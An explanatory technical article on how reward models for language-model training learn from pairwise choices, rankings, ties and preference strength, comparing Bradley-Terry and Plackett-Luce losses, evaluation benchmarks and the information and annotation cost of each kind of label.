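# Pairwise comparisons, rankings, ties and preference strength in reward model training

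## What a reward model learns from a human choice

A reward model takes a prompt and a response to it and returns one number, the score, meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use reward models to improve language models, the systems behind chatbots, at tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect judgements of which responses people like better and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model, called the policy in this role, so that its responses get higher scores.

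A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. In the standard design, the network processes the prompt and response together, and a small linear layer converts its internal state at the end of the text into a single number. Lambert (2026) explains this design, with code, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, because otherwise training can settle on odd, bad responses that score well. Anthropic trained an assistant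 this way in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), using the raw score as the reward. The paper says there was "no good reason" to use the raw score, apart from precedent and simplicity.

### Four kinds of label

The training labels are judgements, made by crowdworkers, experts, other AI models or automatic checkers, that compare responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the usual reason for comparing responses instead of grading them: a rater can know that one response beats another without knowing whether it deserves 7.3 or 8.1. If the losing response is always obviously bad, the reward model learns coarse distinctions but little about subtle ones.

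Take one prompt with four responses, A, B, C and D, whose true scores are 2, 1, 0.8 and 0. In real data nobody knows the true scores. Fixing them here makes it possible to check what each kind of label recovers. An annotator could give:

- a choice: A is better than B;
- a ranking: A, then B, then C, then D, which the Plackett-Luce model can treat as a series of choices of the best remaining response;
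- a tie: neither B nor C is better, or the annotator cannot tell, an outcome to which some probability models give a probability of its own;
- a strength rating: A is significantly better than D, say, while B is only slightly better than C.

The basic case is a choice between two responses. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators most often see just two, and that developers turn whatever they collect into triples of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

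### From a choice to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links choices to scores. It is the assumption that the log odds of preferring one response to another equal the score gap, meaning the first response's score minus the second's. If p is the probability of preferring the first response and g is the gap, then log(p / (1 − p)) = g, and solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) = σ(g).

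The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives even odds. For the four responses the model implies these probabilities:

| Pair | Score gap | Probability of preferring the first |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| A over C | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| A over D | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| B over C | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B over D | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| C over D | 0.8 | 0.69 |

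So even someone who knew the scores exactly would correctly predict a single annotator's choice between B and C only 55% of the time.

Training runs this in the other direction, from choices to scores. Let g now be the score that the reward model gives the chosen response minus the score it gives the rejected one. The model's probability for the choice that the annotator actually made is σ(g). Good scores are those that make all the observed choices jointly probable, and the joint probability of independent choices is a product of such terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. Each comparison therefore contributes the loss

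−log σ(g) = log(1 + e^(−g)).

The slope of this loss with respect to the gap g is −(1 − σ(g)). Its size is the probability the model assigned to the choice the annotator did not make.

| Score gap | Probability of the observed choice | Loss | Size of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The gradient raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's by equal amounts, in proportion to the slope. At a gap of 4, the slope is about one twenty-eighth of its value at 0, so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly affect training, though the slope never reaches zero. A pair in the wrong order with a gap of −1 has a slope of 0.73.

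*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name (DPO), which fits the same preference model without a separate reward model. A response's score in DPO is a constant times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under a fixed reference model.

### What the loss leaves open

Add 10 to the score of every response in the example. A now has 12 and B has 11, the gap is still 1, and the probability is still 0.73. Zhao states the general result: adding any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt x leaves every preference probability unchanged, because

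(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The loss depends only on the gaps between scores for responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of those scores doesn't change it. A score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself. Scores look comparable across prompts, but the labels don't determine whether a response scoring 2 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 1 on another. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores before reinforcement learning so that responses written by OpenAI's labelers averaged 0.

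Comparing responses to different prompts would put their scores on a common scale. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, find no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons, but the common practice is to compare only responses to the same prompt.

Multiplying the scores does change the predicted probabilities. If every score doubles, the probability of A over B goes from 0.73 to 0.88, so the Bradley-Terry model fixes the unit of the scale. Whether that unit matters depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-N sampling picks A under any rescaling that preserves the order. For similar reasons, Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to order responses correctly, which makes the Bradley-Terry model one option among several.

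That argument does not carry over to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The ideal policy for that case, which Zhao derives, multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 1, a policy that initially produced A and D equally often would end up producing A about 7.4 times as often as D. If the reward model had doubled all the gaps, the ratio would be about 55. The size of the gap therefore affects the policy, but the free constant does not, because it cancels in the rescaling.

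### Where the size of a gap comes from

An annotator who chooses A over B reports a direction and no size, and yet the trained model returns a gap of some definite size. With repeated judgements of one pair it is easy to see why. Suppose 100 people compare A and B and 73 of them choose A. The total loss is

73 · log(1 + e^(−g)) + 27 · log(1 + e^g),

which is lowest where σ(g) = 0.73, at a gap of log(73/27), or about 1. A vote of 55 to 45 for B over C gives a gap of 0.2, and a vote of 99 to 1 gives 4.6. The gap reflects how consistently people agree.

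How consistently annotators choose one response over another can differ from how strongly they prefer it. If two responses differ only in a single wrong digit, nearly everyone will pick the correct one and the reward gap will be large, even if the error hardly matters. When responses differ in length, readers with strong and opposite tastes may split evenly, leaving a gap near 0. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions under which consistency and preference strength coincide. They assume that each response has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the higher total, and that the difference between the two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. Under these assumptions, the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly, and a larger difference in value always means more agreement. The assumption that the distribution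 is the same for every pair is doubtful, and both examples above violate it.

When annotators have strong but opposite preferences, a reward model fitted to their votes gives the two responses similar scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In 11% of the pairs, some annotators found one response significantly better while others found the other significantly better. The researchers traced most disagreements in MultiPref and a second dataset to things like verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts, and only a minority to annotators' mistakes.

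Most reward model training data contains no repeated votes. Each response typically appears in one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by users' votes, had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons when Sun and colleagues wrote, or over 26,000 per model.

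If each score were a separate number, a single judgement would make the fitted gap between two scores infinite. The loss log(1 + e^(−g)) keeps falling as the gap g grows, so without an opposing vote it has no minimum. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first and second options a thousand times, and the fitted gap settles near its true value of 1. They compare the first and third only once. With probability 0.73 the first option wins and the fitted gap goes to plus infinity. With probability 0.27 the third wins and the gap goes to minus infinity, which makes the third option look like the best of all. A single comparison of A and B from the running example would have the same effect.

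Reward models mostly avoid this because one network scores every response. Suppose that in a thousand different pairs, one response cites a source and the other does not, annotators choose the one with the source 73% of the time, and the network detects no other relevant difference. The network cannot fit all thousand labels, and its loss is lowest when it scores the response with the source about 1 point higher in each pair. The gap then reflects how consistently annotators choose across similar pairs, rather than how often different annotators agree on the same pair. Its size therefore depends on which pairs the network treats as similar, which is determined by the network as much as by the people who made the choices.

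Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons, a sufficiently smooth true reward and the Bradley-Terry assumption, a neural network recovers the true scores up to an additive constant. Their error bound for the gap between two responses' scores contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. This factor is 4 for an even pair and about 57 at a gap of 4, so the comparisons determine the widest gaps least precisely.

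Too many passes over the same data bring back the problem of the lone pair, at least in part. The InstructGPT developers found that their reward model overfitted after a single pass, and Zhu and colleagues attribute such overfitting to rarely compared responses, whose gaps drift towards the extremes. One pass is still the most common practice, according to Lambert, but Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that more than one can help.

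Zhang and colleagues found that the gaps of trained models matched annotator agreement poorly. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each of two datasets. The models gave similar gaps to disputed and agreed pairs, although the gaps for disputed pairs should ideally be near 0. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote did not fix this. Gaps were somewhat smaller for pairs that most annotators had called ties. For these, the MultiPref model trained on all labels gave the higher-scoring response an average probability of 0.58, against 0.67 for agreed preferences. Noise may explain part of the excess over 0.5, since the higher-scoring response always has a probability of at least 0.5.

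The Anthropic researchers saw a related problem. Their model's predicted probabilities matched people's choices less closely at high scores, which the researchers attributed to a shortage of data on very good responses.

### Measures of accuracy

Most evaluations of reward models ignore the size of the gap and check its sign. Four of them recur in the literature:

- Held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons, set aside from the training data, in which the response that the annotator preferred gets the higher score.
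- RewardBench measures the same share on pairs with a verified better response, in chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.
- RewardBench 2 measures how often the one correct response out of four gets the highest score, with a separate measure for questions that have several correct answers.
- RM-Bench, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, measures whether a correct response outscores one with a subtle error while length and formatting vary.

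Held-out accuracy has a ceiling well below 100% because annotators disagree. In the running example, a model with the true scores would match a single annotator's choice about 73% of the time, averaged over the six pairs. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for some widely used older test sets at between 60 and 70%, which is one reason they built RewardBench from pairs with a checkable answer. Random guessing scores 50% on RewardBench and 25% on the four-way questions of RewardBench 2. Models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

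A reward model can rank two responses correctly while scoring them almost equally. Liu and colleagues report one model's scores for three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. The correct description scored 4.48, a copy with one crucial word wrong scored 4.47, and a longer version with the same error scored 4.66. The first comparison counts as a success, although under the Bradley-Terry formula a gap of 0.01 means the model gives the correct description a barely above 50% chance of being preferred.

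RewardBench 2 has a separate measure, the Ties subset, that takes the size of score differences into account. For a request with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, Malik and colleagues check whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one and whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

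## Turning a ranking of several responses into a training loss

The Bradley-Terry loss compares two responses at a time, so it doesn't apply directly to a ranking of responses A, B, C and D. Developers can split the ranking into the pairs it implies and apply the loss to each pair, or they can fit the Plackett-Luce model, which gives a probability to the whole ranking. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents both methods. With enough complete rankings that follow the Plackett-Luce model, both methods recover the same score gaps. Annotators' mistakes, unfinished rankings and near-duplicate responses affect the two methods differently.

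### The two losses

Number the K responses to a prompt by rank, so that r₁ is the reward model's score for the response the annotator put first and r_K its score for the one put last. The ranking implies K(K−1)/2 comparisons. Splitting into pairs applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each of them and takes the average:

L_pairs = 2/(K(K−1)) · Σ_{i<j} log(1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))).

With the true scores of the running example (2, 1, 0.8 and 0), the ranking A, B, C, D gives six pairwise losses that add up to 1.99 and average 0.33. The nearly even pair, B over C, contributes 0.60 of the 1.99.

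The Plackett-Luce model treats the same ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of the K responses, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and goes on until one is left. At each step, a response's chance of being picked is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over everything still on the list. The probability of the ranking is the product of these chances:

P = Π_{i=1}^{K−1} e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_{i+1}) + … + e^(r_K)).

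The loss is minus the logarithm of that product:

L_PL = Σ_{i=1}^{K−1} [log(e^(r_i) + … + e^(r_K)) − r_i].

| Choice | Still on the list | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D | 0.554 | 0.59 |
| B | B, C, D | 0.457 | 0.78 |
| C | C, D | 0.690 | 0.37 |
| Whole ranking | | 0.175 | 1.74 |

When K = 2, there is only one choice, with probability e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)). Dividing top and bottom by e^(r₁) gives σ(r₁ − r₂), the Bradley-Terry probability. Splitting the ranking into pairs also gives just one pair, so the two losses are the same for K = 2, but they differ for K ≥ 3.

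The product of the six pairwise probabilities in the example is 0.137, against 0.175 for the Plackett-Luce model. The lower number is the probability that six annotators, each judging one pair independently, would all give answers consistent with the order A, B, C, D, which is different from the probability of a ranking. There are 64 possible sets of six answers, of which 24 are orderings and 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. With these scores, the sets with cycles have a total probability of 44%, although no ranking can produce one.

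Splitting still works because each pair, taken alone, is a valid Bradley-Terry comparison. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the order of B and C is settled when the annotator picks one of them. The odds are then e^1 to e^0.8, whatever else is on the list, so B comes first with probability 0.55, the same as under Bradley-Terry. The only error is treating the six comparisons as independent. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proved that the estimates from both losses converge to the true parameters when the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and the reward is a linear function of fixed features, though the Plackett-Luce loss uses large samples more efficiently.

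### Keeping a prompt's pairs together

How developers feed the split pairs to the network can affect overfitting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 InstructGPT paper, describes a reward model trained on labelers' rankings of 4 to 9 responses per prompt. When OpenAI's researchers simply shuffled all the resulting pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted within a single pass. If a prompt has nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. Shuffling scatters those pairs through the dataset, so the model is updated on the same text eight separate times, and one pass over the data resembles eight passes over each response.

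The remedy was to treat all the pairs from a prompt as a single batch element. The network scores each response once, the program uses those scores to compute the difference for every pair, and all the pairs contribute to the same update. This stopped the overfitting, and the paper reports "much improved" validation accuracy and log loss.

Grouping also saves computation, because nearly all of it goes into running the network over the text and very little into subtracting scores. A list of nine responses needs only nine forward passes to produce all 36 comparisons, whereas processing the 36 pairs separately would take 72.

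Dividing the loss by K(K−1)/2 averages it over the pairs in each list. A list of nine yields 36 pairs and a list of four yields 6, so a plain sum would give the longer list about six times the weight. The probability model doesn't imply either weighting. As Lambert explains, averaging stops prompts with many responses from dominating. However, it also makes a pair from a list of nine count for a sixth as much as a pair from a list of four, even though the annotator may have judged it just as carefully.

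The Plackett-Luce loss avoids the shuffling problem because it treats each ranking as one training example. Developers still have to decide how to weight lists of different lengths, since a list of nine responses contributes eight terms to the loss and a list of four contributes three. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) gives a formula that sums the terms, but sample code that divides the sum by K − 1, where K is the number of responses in the list. If the lists vary in length, the formula and the code would produce different models.

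The InstructGPT result compares two ways of batching split pairs. It is sometimes read as support for splitting, but it gives no evidence about whether the Plackett-Luce loss would have done better.

### Errors at the top and at the bottom

Suppose an untrained reward model gives all four responses the same score. The ranking A, B, C, D then pushes the scores up or down with these strengths:

| Response | Splitting, summed over six pairs | Plackett-Luce |
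|---|---|---|
| A | +1.50 | +0.75 |
| B | +0.50 | +0.42 |
| C | −0.50 | −0.08 |
| D | −1.50 | −1.08 |

Splitting the ranking into pairs pushes the first response, A, up as hard as it pushes the last response, D, down. The Plackett-Luce loss pushes D down harder, because the annotator picked A once but passed over D three times.

The same asymmetry shows up when an annotator misplaces a response. Keeping the scores at their true values, the losses for two bad rankings are:

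| Ranking given | Sum of pair losses | Plackett-Luce loss |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.99 | 1.74 |
| D, A, B, C (worst response first) | 5.79 | 3.70 |
| B, C, D, A (best response last) | 6.19 | 5.28 |

When a ranking is split into pairs, putting the best response last or the worst response first reverses K − 1 pairs, here three of the six. Under Plackett-Luce, putting D, the worst response, first makes only the first choice wrong, because the remaining choices are sensible once D is removed. Putting A, the best response, last makes all three choices wrong, because the annotator passed over A each time. An annotator who skims a long correct answer and ranks it last therefore does more damage to a Plackett-Luce fit than one who mistakenly ranks a bad answer first.

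The Plackett-Luce model assumes that annotators build a ranking from the top down, but some may instead remove the worst response first and work upwards. If they pick the worst response with probability proportional to e^(−score), the ranking B, A, C, D has probability 0.065, compared with 0.098 when working from the top. Yet both procedures put A above B, or B above C, exactly as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Splitting rankings into pairs therefore recovers the right score gaps from either kind of annotator, while the Plackett-Luce loss exactly fits only those who work from the top.

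### Ties, partial rankings and best-only choices

Annotators don't always give a complete strict order. If one ranks A first, D last and B level with C, the ranking is still easy to split into pairs by leaving out the pair B and C and keeping the other five.

The Plackett-Luce model gives ties zero probability. If B and C are tied, one fix is to add the probabilities of the two possible orders, 0.175 for A, B, C, D and 0.152 for A, C, B, D. This assumes that the annotator ordered B and C but didn't report the order, not that they judged them equally good. Roitman recommends a version of the model that gives tied items equal probability. However, his sample code ranks responses by sorting the annotators' scores, which puts equal scores in an arbitrary order that the loss then treats as a real preference.

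The Plackett-Luce model handles partial rankings better than splitting them into pairs does. An annotator who names the top three of eight responses, in order, has made the model's first three choices. The loss keeps only the terms for those choices, and each denominator includes every response not yet chosen. Splitting can use 18 of the 28 pairs, with 3 among the top three and 15 between a top-three response and one of the other five. The ten pairs among the bottom five have no label.

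The shortest partial ranking is a best-only choice, in which the annotator picks one winner from the list. Only the first Plackett-Luce term survives:

L_best = log(e^(r₁) + … + e^(r_K)) − r₁.

This is the ordinary loss for a classifier with K classes, where the correct class is the winner. A related loss, ListNet, replaces the single winner with a target probability that each response is the best, which would suit prompts where several annotators have voted. Developers can also split a best-only choice into K − 1 pairs, with the winner beating each of the others. If the Plackett-Luce model holds, this also recovers the correct reward gaps, because whenever either A or B wins the list, A is the winner with probability σ(r_A − r_B).

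### When the rest of the list matters

All of these results for best-only choices assume the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of picking any two options stays the same whatever else is on the list. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that preferences between texts violate this assumption because almost any text has near-equivalents.

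Their simplest example has three messages that guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the population prefers dogs and the other half prefers cats. People split evenly between "dog" and "cat", so those two messages get equal scores, and "feline" should get the same score as "cat" because it means the same thing. With all three on the list, the model predicts that a third of people will pick each. But half would still pick "dog", and the cat lovers would divide between the two synonyms.

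Xu and colleagues showed that this can make a reward model less accurate than random guessing. They used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", with short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4. They had GPT-4 simulate annotators who looked for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. A reward model trained on 800 choices between one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. A second model was trained on 800 choices of the best of four answers, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but this model's accuracy fell below 50%.

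Three nearly interchangeable answers share 70% of the choices, so each gets about 23%. The lone short answer gets the other 30%. The loss compares individual responses, so its best fit gives the short answer the highest score.

Complete rankings would have avoided the reversal, at least in an idealised version of the experiment. Suppose that 70% of annotators put the three fuller answers, in random order, above the short one, and that the other 30% put the short one first. Give the reward model one score for each kind of answer and unlimited data. The fitted probability of preferring a fuller answer to the short one, which should be 0.70, then works out as follows:

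| Label | Loss | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | Bradley-Terry | 0.70 |
| Best of four | First Plackett-Luce term | 0.44 |
| Best of four | Split into three pairs | 0.44 |
| Ranking of four | Split into six pairs | 0.70 |
| Ranking of four | Plackett-Luce | 0.80 |

Splitting the best-only choices into pairs doesn't fix the problem, because a win for the short answer produces three pairs against fuller answers, while a win for a fuller answer produces only one pair against the short one. With complete rankings, splitting gives the right probability, because it needs only each pair's own probability to follow the Bradley-Terry model. The Plackett-Luce loss gets the direction of the preference right but overestimates its strength, because the short answer loses three choices in a row when it comes last and wins only one when it comes first.

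The experiment used one prompt, simulated annotators and a deliberately lopsided list, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is. A theoretical result in the same paper suggests that the risk grows as the policy improves. Suppose a population has two tastes, and the policy produces the kind of response the majority prefers 80% of the time. If annotators choose only the best response from lists of four, the reward model favours the minority's kind unless the majority is larger than about 66%. With lists of two, it favours the majority's kind however small the majority is.

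### Which route developers have taken

Lambert names Starling 7B and 34B, two popular early models trained with RLHF, as examples of K-wise training, which uses the Plackett-Luce loss on whole rankings. He adds that none of the many changes to the standard loss has become the single best practice.

Few studies directly compare the two losses on the same kind of rankings, and a recent one comes from robotics. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by progress on its task. They trained some reward models on the rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss and others on pairs split from the rankings, then used the models' scores to train the arm. One or the other of these two methods had the highest average success rate among the preference-based methods in two of the three tasks. In every task, the Plackett-Luce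 version was competitive with or better than the alternatives with at least one of the three list lengths, though this is a lenient test because it allows three attempts.

Katkuri and colleagues summarise earlier work with mixed results. Lee, Yi and Oh found that splitting rankings into pairs took less computation and performed better in practice than the Plackett-Luce model. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that the Plackett-Luce model is more robust than splitting when preferences are almost certain, where a small change in one comparison can greatly shift others. For complete rankings, these findings give no strong reason to abandon splitting, which also makes weaker assumptions.

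### Rankings do not produce absolute scores

Some surveys claim more for rankings than the mathematics supports. Roitman writes that Bradley-Terry models learn only differences in reward, whereas "listwise models learn absolute reward scale", listwise being the usual word for losses computed on a whole list. This is easy to check. Add 10 to every score in the running example, and the probability of choosing A first becomes

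e^12 / (e^12 + e^11 + e^10.8 + e^10).

Every term contains the factor e^10, which cancels and leaves 0.554 as before. The factor also cancels at each later choice. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore leaves the Plackett-Luce loss unchanged, as with the Bradley-Terry loss. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues require the parameters to sum to zero in their analysis of both models, to uniquely determine the true parameters.

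If "scale" refers to the unit of the scores, the statement is true of listwise losses, because doubling every score raises the probability of the ranking A, B, C, D from 0.175 to 0.370. But the Bradley-Terry model also fixes the unit, so this property isn't unique to listwise losses.

A single ranking shows the order of the responses but not how much better one is than another. An annotator writes A, B, C, D whether A is much better than B or only slightly better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, credits the Plackett-Luce model with capturing relative margins across the whole list at once, but the model can't get those margins from a single ranking. As with pairs, the size of a fitted gap comes from how consistently annotators order similar responses.

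Ranking four responses to a prompt has the advantage of placing them all on one scale, whichever loss the developers use. Two separate choices, A over B and C over D, don't show how A compares with C, so the scores of the first pair could shift by any amount relative to the second. A ranking does not link the scores of responses to different prompts.

Fixing the zero point requires extra information. One option is to train on separate ratings of each response. *ModelLens* (2026), a system that predicts which AI model will perform best on a given task, combines a pairwise loss and a Plackett-Luce loss with a third that fits measured performance directly. But it standardises performance within each group of models, so the target is still relative to the group's average. Another option is to add an anchor, an extra item whose score is always 0. *ResponseRank* (2025), which ranks comparisons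 by strength instead of ranking responses, adds one to every list. Adding 10 to all the other scores would then change the probabilities, because the anchor's score stays at 0.

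## How much a ranking teaches, and what it costs to collect

A ranking of four responses implies six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine implies 36, but these comparisons overlap, so a ranking teaches less than that many independent comparisons would. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so the third comparison adds nothing. Even one result changes the odds of the others. When three responses are equally good, A beats C half the time, but among the orders that put A above B, A beats C two times out of three.

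Counting possible outcomes gives a rough idea of how much the pairwise comparisons implied by a ranking overlap. If four responses are equally good, ranking them gives about 4.6 bits of information (24 possible orders), while six independent comparisons give 6 bits (64 possible results). For nine responses, a ranking gives about 18.5 bits and 36 independent comparisons give 36.

### Counting the information

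The value of the answers for training depends on how precisely they determine the score gaps. Fisher information measures this precision. In large samples, doubling the Fisher information halves the variance of the best possible estimate. The calculation below is derived directly from the Plackett-Luce formula, not taken from a published paper, and assumes that all K responses have the same true score.

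In a single choice of the best of m responses, each response wins with probability 1/m. The information the choice carries about one response's score is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with that probability, (1/m)(1 − 1/m). The total over all m responses is 1 − 1/m, which is 1/2 for a pair.

A ranking is a series of such choices, first from K responses, then from K − 1, and so on down to 2. Its total is

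(1 − 1/K) + (1 − 1/(K−1)) + … + (1 − 1/2) = K − H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

Dividing by 1/2 converts the total into units of one independent comparison between two responses picked at random from the same K:

information in a ranking = 2(K − H) random pairs.

Because the responses are interchangeable, rankings and random pairs both spread their information evenly over all the gaps, so the ratio holds for each gap as well as for the total. With K = 4, the three choices contribute 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, which add up to 1.92, as much information as about 3.8 random pairs. With K = 9, a ranking gives as much as about 12.3 pairs.

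| Responses ranked | Implied pairs | Information in the full ranking | Information recovered after splitting into pairs | Information in a best-only choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 |

A best-only choice carries 2(1 − 1/K) units, so it can never be worth more than two pairs, however long the list.

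The result doesn't depend heavily on the scores being equal. With the running example's scores of 2, 1, 0.8 and 0, the same sum gives about 4.2 random pairs. The figure approaches six only when the scores are so far apart that the outcome of every comparison is nearly certain, and each pair then carries almost no information.

### How much each loss recovers

The Plackett-Luce loss uses all the information in a ranking if the model is right. Splitting the ranking into pairs loses some of it, because the split loss treats overlapping comparisons as independent. At equal scores, the split loss uses 3K(K−1)/(2(K+1)) units of information, calculated as the square of its curvature divided by the variance of its gradient. That is 94% of the available information for K = 4 and 88% for K = 9, and the share never falls below 75%.

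This is a special case of a result by Zhu and colleagues, who proved that the Plackett-Luce estimate has the lower variance in large samples. They also simulated between 10 and 500 rankings of four and of nine responses, drawing the responses' features and the true parameters from a three-dimensional Gaussian. The error shrank with both losses as the number of rankings grew. The Plackett-Luce error was smaller, and by a wider margin for rankings of nine, as the calculation above suggests.

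The simulation gave both methods ideal conditions. The reward was a linear function of three known features, and the Plackett-Luce model itself generated the rankings. A real reward model learns its own features, and real annotators follow no exact formula, so the result measures only the accuracy lost to splitting under ideal conditions. An older paper, *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014), also suggests that this loss is modest. It showed that under the Plackett-Luce model, both methods come within a logarithmic factor of the lowest error that any method could guarantee.

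For years, the error guarantees for learning from rankings didn't reflect the benefit of longer lists. The bound that Zhu and colleagues proved for the Plackett-Luce loss gets worse as K, the number of responses in each list, grows, which they attribute to a loose proof. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, gave what they believe is the first guarantee that improves with list length. With T lists of K responses each, their bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT), so ranking eight responses instead of two halves it. The guarantee depends on an algorithm that picks which responses to show, favouring those whose scores are most uncertain. It also doesn't account for annotation time, and ranking eight responses takes longer than comparing two.

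The information count also helps with weighting lists of different lengths. After splitting into pairs, a list of nine holds 10.8 units of information and a list of four holds 3.6. At equal scores, the estimate is therefore most precise when the longer list gets three times the weight of the shorter one. InstructGPT's averaged loss weights the two lists equally, while a plain sum over pairs gives the longer list six times the weight.

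### A budget of twelve responses

Sorting four responses by comparing two at a time takes at least five comparisons in the worst case, because there are 24 possible orders and four comparisons have only 16 possible results. By the same reasoning, sorting nine responses takes at least 19 comparisons.

| Plan | Prompts covered | Comparisons the annotator makes | Information, in random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
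| Six pairs | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Four rankings of three | 4 | 12 | 9.3 |
| Three rankings of four | 3 | 15 | 11.5 |
| Two rankings of six | 2 | 20 | 14.2 |

Three rankings of four responses yield nearly twice as much information as six pairs, for the same amount of reading. But they take 15 comparisons instead of 6, so each comparison yields less information, about 0.77 units instead of 1. A ranking of nine yields only 0.65 units per comparison.

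Which plan is cheaper depends on how long each part takes. Let p be the time to read the prompt, a the time to read a response and b the time to compare two responses already read. A pair costs p + 2a + b for one unit of information, and a ranking of four costs p + 4a + 5b for 3.8 units. The ranking is cheaper per unit as long as

b < 2.4p + 3.1a.

Pairs would give more information per hour of annotator time only if a single comparison took more than three times as long as reading a response. For a ranking of nine, the limit is b < 1.7p + 2.4a. Reading here includes checking a response's facts or running its code, because the annotator does this once per response.

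Rankings most reduce the reading needed per unit of information when prompts are long. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its Llama 2 language models, lists average lengths for several preference datasets in tokens (words or pieces of words). In OpenAI's summarisation data, the text to be summarised averages 336 tokens and a summary 35. At those lengths, an annotator reads about 406 tokens per unit of information with pairs and 124 with rankings of four. In Meta's own data, prompts average 31 tokens and responses 234. For a single exchange of that size, the annotator reads about 500 tokens per unit with pairs and 250 with rankings of four.

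All these units measure how well the labels determine the gaps among the responses the annotator saw. They don't measure how well a reward model handles new prompts, which may depend more on the number of prompts in the data. Six pairs cover twice as many prompts as three rankings of four responses, but the calculation doesn't account for that.

### One annotator, many comparisons

The calculation also assumes that the Plackett-Luce model holds exactly, which favors rankings. Under this model, comparisons that share no response have independent results, even when they come from the same ranking. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) used this property in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* A ranking of four therefore contains two independent comparisons, such as A against B and C against D, and a ranking of K contains K/2, rounded down. These numbers are lower than 3.8 and 12.3 because they ignore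 what the overlapping comparisons add.

Wang and colleagues used this property to reduce the number of questions annotators must answer by a factor proportional to K. Their method fills a list with copies of the same two items, so one ranking gives several independent votes on the same pair. They warned that this benefit "might be an artifact of the PL model", since a real person is unlikely to rank each copy independently. An annotator who sees the same two answers repeatedly will notice and give the same verdict each time.

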